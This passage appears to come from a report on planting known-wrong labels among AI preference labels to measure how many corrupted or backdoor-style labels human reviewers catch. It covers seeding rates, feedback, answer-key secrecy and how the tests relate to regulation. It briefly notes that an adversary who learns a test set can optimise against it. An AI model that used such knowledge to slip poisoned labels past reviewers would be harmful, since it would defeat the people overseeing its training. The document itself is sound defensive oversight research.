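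It also appears in expert work. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's breast-screening service. They spread the 100 cases over nine months so that cancer would not become noticeably more common in the radiologists' daily work. Six radiologists later reviewed all 100 cases in one session, where half the cases had cancer. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of the cancers in daily work than in that session. Some of the difference may have come from knowing that the session was a test. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites this experiment and puts radiologists' miss rates at up to 30%.

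Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons of low target prevalence (1% to 30%) with medium prevalence (40% to 60%) from 29 publications. At low prevalence, people's ability to tell targets from other items barely changed, but their threshold for answering "present" rose by 1.8 standard deviations on average. Professionals shifted about as much as novices. The average is probably too high, because the smaller studies reported larger shifts, a sign of publication bias, and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had usable data. Few studies tested a prevalence below 1%, where many real spot-checks would fall.

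A change in threshold alone can greatly weaken a detection guarantee. Suppose the organisation's reviewers catch 80% of wrong labels and falsely reject 5% of correct ones at 26% prevalence. If their threshold then rises by the amount that would explain the increase in the miss rate from 7% to 30% in the 2005 experiment, their catch rate falls to 46% and their false rejection rate to 0.5%. The chance that they catch at least one wrong label among 299 labels with 1% corrupted drops from 91% to 75%. This calculation is pessimistic because the volunteers' prevalence fell from 50% to 1%, while the reviewers' would fall only from 26%. It also shows that a low false rejection rate can be a sign that reviewers are missing more wrong labels.

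Researchers disagree about why people miss rare targets. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* suggests that people get so used to pressing "absent" that they press it too soon, but limits this explanation to some circumstances. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that people look at fewer objects in each image when targets are rare. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, tested 60 people at 10% and 50% prevalence and attribute most of the misses to drifting attention. The remedy depends on the cause, because an "are you sure?" prompt might prevent a hasty keypress but would do little for a reviewer who read two long answers without taking them in.

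### Rarity can also make people stricter

Reviewing a label is partly a search, because the reviewer may have to find one false statement in a long answer, and partly a classification, because the reviewer has to decide what counts as wrong. In search, people tend to miss more targets when targets are rare, which is called the low-prevalence effect. In classification, rarity can have the opposite effect. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments by Levari and colleagues in which people sorted items one at a time without learning whether they were right. As one category became rarer, people began to include items they would previously have left out of it. Lyu and colleagues reproduced this result, then found that the low-prevalence effect returned when people were told whether each answer was correct.

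The same pattern is weaker in more practical tasks. When people looked for road hazards or cancerous blood cells without feedback, rarity produced no reliable shift in either direction. In the combined visual-search data, feedback after every trial was associated with a larger rise in the threshold, probably because nearly all the feedback confirms that "absent" was correct when targets are rare.

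Label reviewers usually receive no feedback on individual decisions, so the 2005 result may overstate their problem. A reviewer who has accepted 80 good labels in a row could even start rejecting answers for small flaws. The closest evidence from people checking AI output is the emissions experiment, where starting with a run of wrong figures made no difference to later catches. But each participant saw only ten figures, at least 40% of them wrong. Nobody can therefore confidently predict how much a catch rate measured when 26% of labels are wrong will change when 1% are, or in which direction.

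### Planted errors change what reviewers look for

The advantage of the mixed queue over a separate test is that reviewers judge the three real corrupted labels in the same sitting as the 100 planted ones, so the 80% catch rate applies to those three if they are the same kinds of error.

Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested what happens when the kinds differ. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a T among L shapes. A T appeared in 10% of 250 ordinary trials, and some students also got 50 extra trials, scattered among the others, that all contained a T. This raised the overall prevalence to 25%, almost the same as in the organisation's queue. Students who got the extra trials found more of the Ts in the ordinary trials.

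Later experiments used two targets, T and O, each present in 10% of ordinary trials. In one of them, 81 students got 50 extra trials, 40 containing one letter and ten containing the other:

| Letter | Share of all trials, with extras | Found in ordinary trials, without extras | Found in ordinary trials, with extras |
|---|---|---|---|
| The letter in 40 extra trials | 27.5% | 70.5% | 78.9% |
| The letter in ten extra trials | 12.5% | 66.9% | 69.9% |

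The three-point rise for the second letter could easily be due to chance. In another experiment, students got no better at finding a letter that never appeared in the extra trials. Eye tracking suggested a possible explanation, since students looked first at shapes resembling the letter shown most often in the extra trials but did not inspect more items.

About half of the 81 students received no feedback, and nothing distinguished the extra trials from the ordinary ones. This arrangement is the most like unmarked planted errors. The students without feedback still got better at finding the letter that appeared more often, but not the other letter.

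If reviewers respond in the same way, planting 100 factual slips teaches them to look for factual slips. Suppose they would catch 60% of every kind of error in an ordinary queue, and planting raises the rate for slips to 80% but leaves the rate for omissions unchanged. The organisation would report 80%, which implies a 91% chance of detecting 1% corruption by reviewing 299 labels. If an attacker corrupted labels only by rewarding omissions, the chance would be 83%. The planted set therefore needs many errors of the kind the organisation most fears. Letters are much simpler than preference labels, though, and Becker and colleagues think varied examples of a broad category, such as weapons, might help people find the whole category.

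### The price of a realistic seeding rate

The seeding rate is the share of items in the queue that are planted errors. The organisation can lower it by mixing the same 100 errors with more real AI labels, which need no expert certification but do take reviewers' time. This table assumes three minutes per item and 1% of the real labels corrupted:

| Seeding rate | Items reviewed to place 100 planted errors | Hours of reviewing | Prevalence reviewers see |
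|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 399 | 20 | 26% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 50 | 11% |
| 5% | 2,000 | 100 | 6% |
| 2% | 5,000 | 250 | 3% |
| 1% | 10,000 | 500 | 2% |

At a seeding rate of 2%, the test takes more than 12 times as long as the original queue, but most of that time goes to checking real labels, which make up 4,900 of the 5,000 items. With a catch rate of 80%, reviewing that many would give a 95% chance of detecting corruption that affects as little as 0.08% of labels. An organisation worried about backdoors may need a sample of that size anyway, and planting errors at 2% would then add almost no work beyond certifying them.

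Others can spread the planting over time, as Evans and colleagues did. An organisation that checks 299 new labels a month and makes 5% of its queue planted errors will plant about 16 a month, so it will collect 100 results in a little over six months. It can pool those results only if neither the labeler nor the review team has changed much in that time.

Planting errors permanently removes most of the need to extrapolate. If every queue has a seeding rate of 5%, reviewers see about 6% wrong labels whether or not anyone is calculating a catch rate that month, so the catch rate is measured under the same conditions as the real checking. If an organisation instead runs a single test at 26% and then does a year of spot-checks with nothing planted, it has to guess how much the catch rate changes.

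An organisation can also measure that change by randomly assigning reviewers to a high or a low seeding rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the catch rate from 80% to 65%, each group needs to judge about 135 planted errors, even if judgments are independent. A group with a 2% seeding rate would have to review 6,750 items, which takes about 340 hours. For most organisations, permanent planting at 5% or 10% will be a better use of the time.

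### Feedback and openly marked gold items

An organisation could go further and tell reviewers how they did. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* tested this with workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk who drew boxes around faces in photographs. The 140 images had 1 to 14 faces each, with ten images for each number of faces. The researchers scored each answer by how closely its boxes overlapped the correct ones, and a missed face scored zero.

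In the "visible gold" conditions, some images were gold items that workers learned about as soon as they had submitted an answer. The screen showed the faces they had missed, any boxes that matched no face, and their accuracy on each box. The researchers tried several schedules:

| Condition | Average overlap with the correct boxes |
|---|---|
| No visible gold | 73.7% |
| A fixed number of gold items at the start | 75.5% |
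| One gold item for every four other tasks | 75.5% |
| Frequent gold items at first, then one for every 19 other tasks | 75.7% |
| One for every four, with a bonus in place of a warning | 74.7% |
| Improved version | 79.3% |

Workers in the first four visible-gold conditions got either a warning that poor work could exclude them from future tasks or a bonus for accuracy, and the difference between the two was not significant. The improved version still made gold items less frequent over time, but gave another one to anyone who failed one. It also blocked workers after three failures in a row if their average was too low, paid bonuses by tier, and displayed each worker's running score. Because the researchers introduced all these changes together, the study does not show which of them produced the gain. It also does not show whether visible gold items work better than hidden ones, because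 the comparison group had no hidden gold items.

The quality of workers' labels fell as they completed more images if they saw gold items only at the start or not at all, but held steady if gold items kept appearing. The effect of a short training session before a spot-check may therefore wear off before the last label.

A test that improves reviewers changes the catch rate it measures, which complicates any detection guarantee based on that rate. Suppose reviewers catch 35 of the first 50 planted errors, learn from the feedback, and catch 45 of the next 50. Their overall catch rate is 80%, but it was 70% in the first half of the queue and 90% in the second. If the feedback then stops, their catch rate in the next review may differ from both.

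The organisation can get both benefits by using separate items for each. It openly marks some gold items and explains the right answer as soon as the reviewer has decided. It leaves others unmarked, gives no immediate feedback on them, and calculates the catch rate only from these unmarked items. It has to keep using the marked items for as long as it relies on the rate, because the rate was measured on reviewers who receive them.

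The effect of feedback also depends on which items receive it. Reviewers can learn from feedback on planted errors that errors occur and what they look like, but feedback on every label in a clean queue mostly confirms that accepting was right, which could make them more lenient. Becker and colleagues recommend immediate feedback especially after a missed target, because someone who never noticed the target cannot learn from it that targets are common.

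### Reviewers who expect traps

Reviewers who learn that the queue contains planted errors can also start rejecting too much. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies for the low-prevalence effect, and only one made people find more rare targets. That remedy, short bursts of frequent targets with feedback, also raised false alarms. In a mammography task that Caruso and colleagues describe, exaggerated feedback about missed cancers made people far too ready to report one. Becker and colleagues saw no rise in false alarms, but the letters in their task were so easy to tell apart that false alarms hardly ever happened.

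In label review, wary reviewers create more work for the expert panel that checks rejected labels. If reviewers reject 15% of correct labels instead of 5%, the 299 sampled labels produce about 44 false rejections instead of 15, and the panel needs 11 hours instead of about four. If the organisation skips the panel's check, it discards good labels, possibly including the unusual answers that reviewers find hardest to judge.

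A false rejection rate measured in a queue with planted errors can also distort estimates for a queue without them. Suppose reviewers reject 8% of the labels in an ordinary spot-check, where they catch 80% of wrong labels and falsely reject 3% of correct ones. The estimated share of wrong labels is then 6.5%. If the estimate instead uses the 7% false rejection rate measured when reviewers were watching for planted errors, it falls to 1.4%, and the organisation may conclude that nothing is wrong.

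Every queue with planted errors should therefore include control items, and any score that reviewers see should weight the two equally.

### Running the test

One person, outside both the review team and the team that operates the labeler, should hold the answer key. The key lists each planted error and control item by number, with its correct answer and its kind. Before the review starts, the key holder gives someone else a locked copy, so that nobody can later change which items count. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a conceptual paper on AI systems that write and test software, Ghanem (2026) advises treating such sets as sensitive and rotating them, because an adversary who learns a set's contents can optimise against it.

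The organisation also needs a rule for disputes before it sees any results. Reviewers will object that some of the labels they accepted were reasonable, and a few will be right. If the key holder re-examines only the missed items and drops the doubtful ones, the catch rate can only rise. The expert panel should instead re-examine every disputed item along with an equal number of caught ones, without knowing which is which. The number of planted errors should stay fixed, because stopping when the catch rate looks good also inflates it.

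The test should take place under normal working conditions. For cases drawn from past work, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) recommends that evaluators first establish the right answer with enough time and resources, then see what overseers catch under their usual load. A reviewer who catches 85% of label errors with ten minutes per label but 60% with three has a workload problem that more training is unlikely to fix.

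Planted labels must never reach the training data. The simplest safeguard is to put them only in the review software and build the training set from the original label file, not from that software's export. Reviewers' decisions on gold items must not change any label either. Some review tools reverse a preference label when a reviewer rejects it, so wrongly rejecting a control item would turn a correct label into a wrong one. Many organisations also retrain the labeler on reviewers' corrections, so they have to remove gold items from that data too. Before training begins, the key holder checks the final file against the key to confirm that it contains no planted labels. Leftover errors written to imitate an attack would be worse than random noise, because they would all push the model the same way.

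### Scores and discipline

Managers will want to use each reviewer's catch rate. US airport screeners must take remedial training if their monthly score on projected weapons falls below a standard, according to Becker and colleagues. Punishing reviewers for low scores is riskier than training them, for two reasons. With 20 planted errors per person, much of the gap between two reviewers can be luck. Reviewers who fear for their jobs also have reason to reject whenever they are in doubt, warn each other about suspicious items, and hide that they recognised a planted error. The organisation needs to know which errors were recognised to correct its estimate.

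Consequences also change which reviewers are measured. In the visible-gold study, many workers left after a few tasks once they met quality checks. The researchers considered this a good result, and it probably improved the quality of the boxes. The version with blocks and bonuses produced the best work. But the catch rate of the people who stay is weak evidence of how accurate the labels are that others checked before leaving.

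An organisation still has to act when somebody is not really reviewing. The ICO expects organisations to have processes for re-reviewing or overturning decisions if, for example, there is "one rogue human reviewer". If a reviewer catches only two of 20 planted errors, the organisation has reason to recheck the labels that person accepted straight away, whatever happens to the reviewer. For everybody else, the safest course is to share only the team's catch rate for each kind of error within the organisation, and to give individuals their own results privately.

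### Telling reviewers, or keeping the test secret

The argument for keeping the test secret is that people behave differently when they know they are being tested. An organisation would learn more from an unannounced test than an announced one about how reliable its spot-checks were last year, when nothing was planted. Reviewers who don't know about the test also have no reason to look for clues to which errors were planted.

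A secret test stops working properly once reviewers notice it. They may assume that every odd label is a trap, and may stop trusting what managers tell them about the work. The visible-gold researchers also point out that workers can report a wrong answer key when gold items are open, but not when they are hidden. A reviewer with a low score may therefore have been marked down for rejecting a label that really was wrong. Individual scores are also records about identifiable people, so reviewers have a fair claim to know that the records exist, who sees them and how long the organisation keeps them.

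The Houston laboratory avoided most of this conflict because its analysts knew that mock cases existed but not which ones they were. An organisation can do the same with labels. Before reviewers agree to the work, it tells them that some items are tests, that some of those tests have correct labels, and what it will do with the results. It keeps secret which items are tests until the batch is over, then shows reviewers the answers, hears their objections and stops using those items. If planting is permanent, any extra alertness becomes part of the normal working conditions that the catch rate describes.

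Whether to announce the seeding rate is harder to settle, but leaving it out seems wiser. Caruso and colleagues conclude that feedback affects people largely by changing how common they expect targets to be, so a reviewer who hears "one in 20" may look for one error in 20 labels and relax after finding it. Announcing a false rate would be a mistake because it would make every later statement about the review less credible, even though experimenters have reduced misses by falsely telling people they had overlooked targets.

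### Suggestions and duties

Becker and colleagues say that many countries require planted tests, called threat image projection, in aviation baggage screening. No comparable rule applies to people who check the output of AI systems, and the documents that mention planted errors mostly present them as optional.

The ICO lists "mystery shopping" exercises under "options to consider", not under "ways to meet our expectations". Its expectations include a manageable caseload and adequate training. It describes the exercises for cases where "the human disagrees with the AI", which is narrower than planting wrong labels throughout a queue. The guidance concerns decisions about people, so it would not normally cover a label on a training example.

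In a report for Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, Reid and colleagues at the Gradient Institute are more specific than the ICO. They suggest putting known-bad outputs among the items awaiting approval and measuring how often reviewers catch them. They would track this detection rate alongside queue length, approvals per hour and time spent on each item. If the load exceeds what reviewers can sustain, the organisation should slow the system down, pause low-priority AI agents or add reviewers. The report makes no policy recommendations, so these are controls that an organisation may choose.

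Ghanem uses reviewers' unaided catch rate to judge whether they are competent, and their catch rate over time to judge whether they are still paying attention. He reports no experiment of his own, but argues that planted faults help maintain that attention, citing research in which people monitoring a reliable machine became complacent and recovered when its reliability varied. He also proposes dividing the miss rate on a system's own errors by the miss rate on errors planted independently of it. If reviewers miss 40% of the labeler's natural errors and 20% of the planted ones, the ratio is 2. Ghanem reads a ratio above 1 as a sign that the checker shares the system's blind spots. In label review, it could equally mean that the planted errors were too easy.

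Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk AI systems and can intervene or stop them. Ghanem notes that the Act also requires overseers to be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Article 14 does not require planted errors or set a minimum catch rate. Planted errors would be good evidence that oversight is effective, but a provider could choose other evidence.

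Outside experiments, published catch rates are scarce. Airports collect a lot of data on projected weapons, but Becker and colleagues say that the US results are classified, which also makes it hard for outsiders to learn which settings work best. At AI companies, Pistillo and colleagues found published tests of the automatic monitors but none of the human reviewers behind them. The Houston laboratory comes closest to full disclosure because it published its examiners' answers on mock firearms cases, including the inconclusive ones. An organisation that followed its example with labels would publish how many errors of each kind it planted and how many reviewers caught, the results on control items, the seeding rate, and whether reviewers knew that the queue contained tests.
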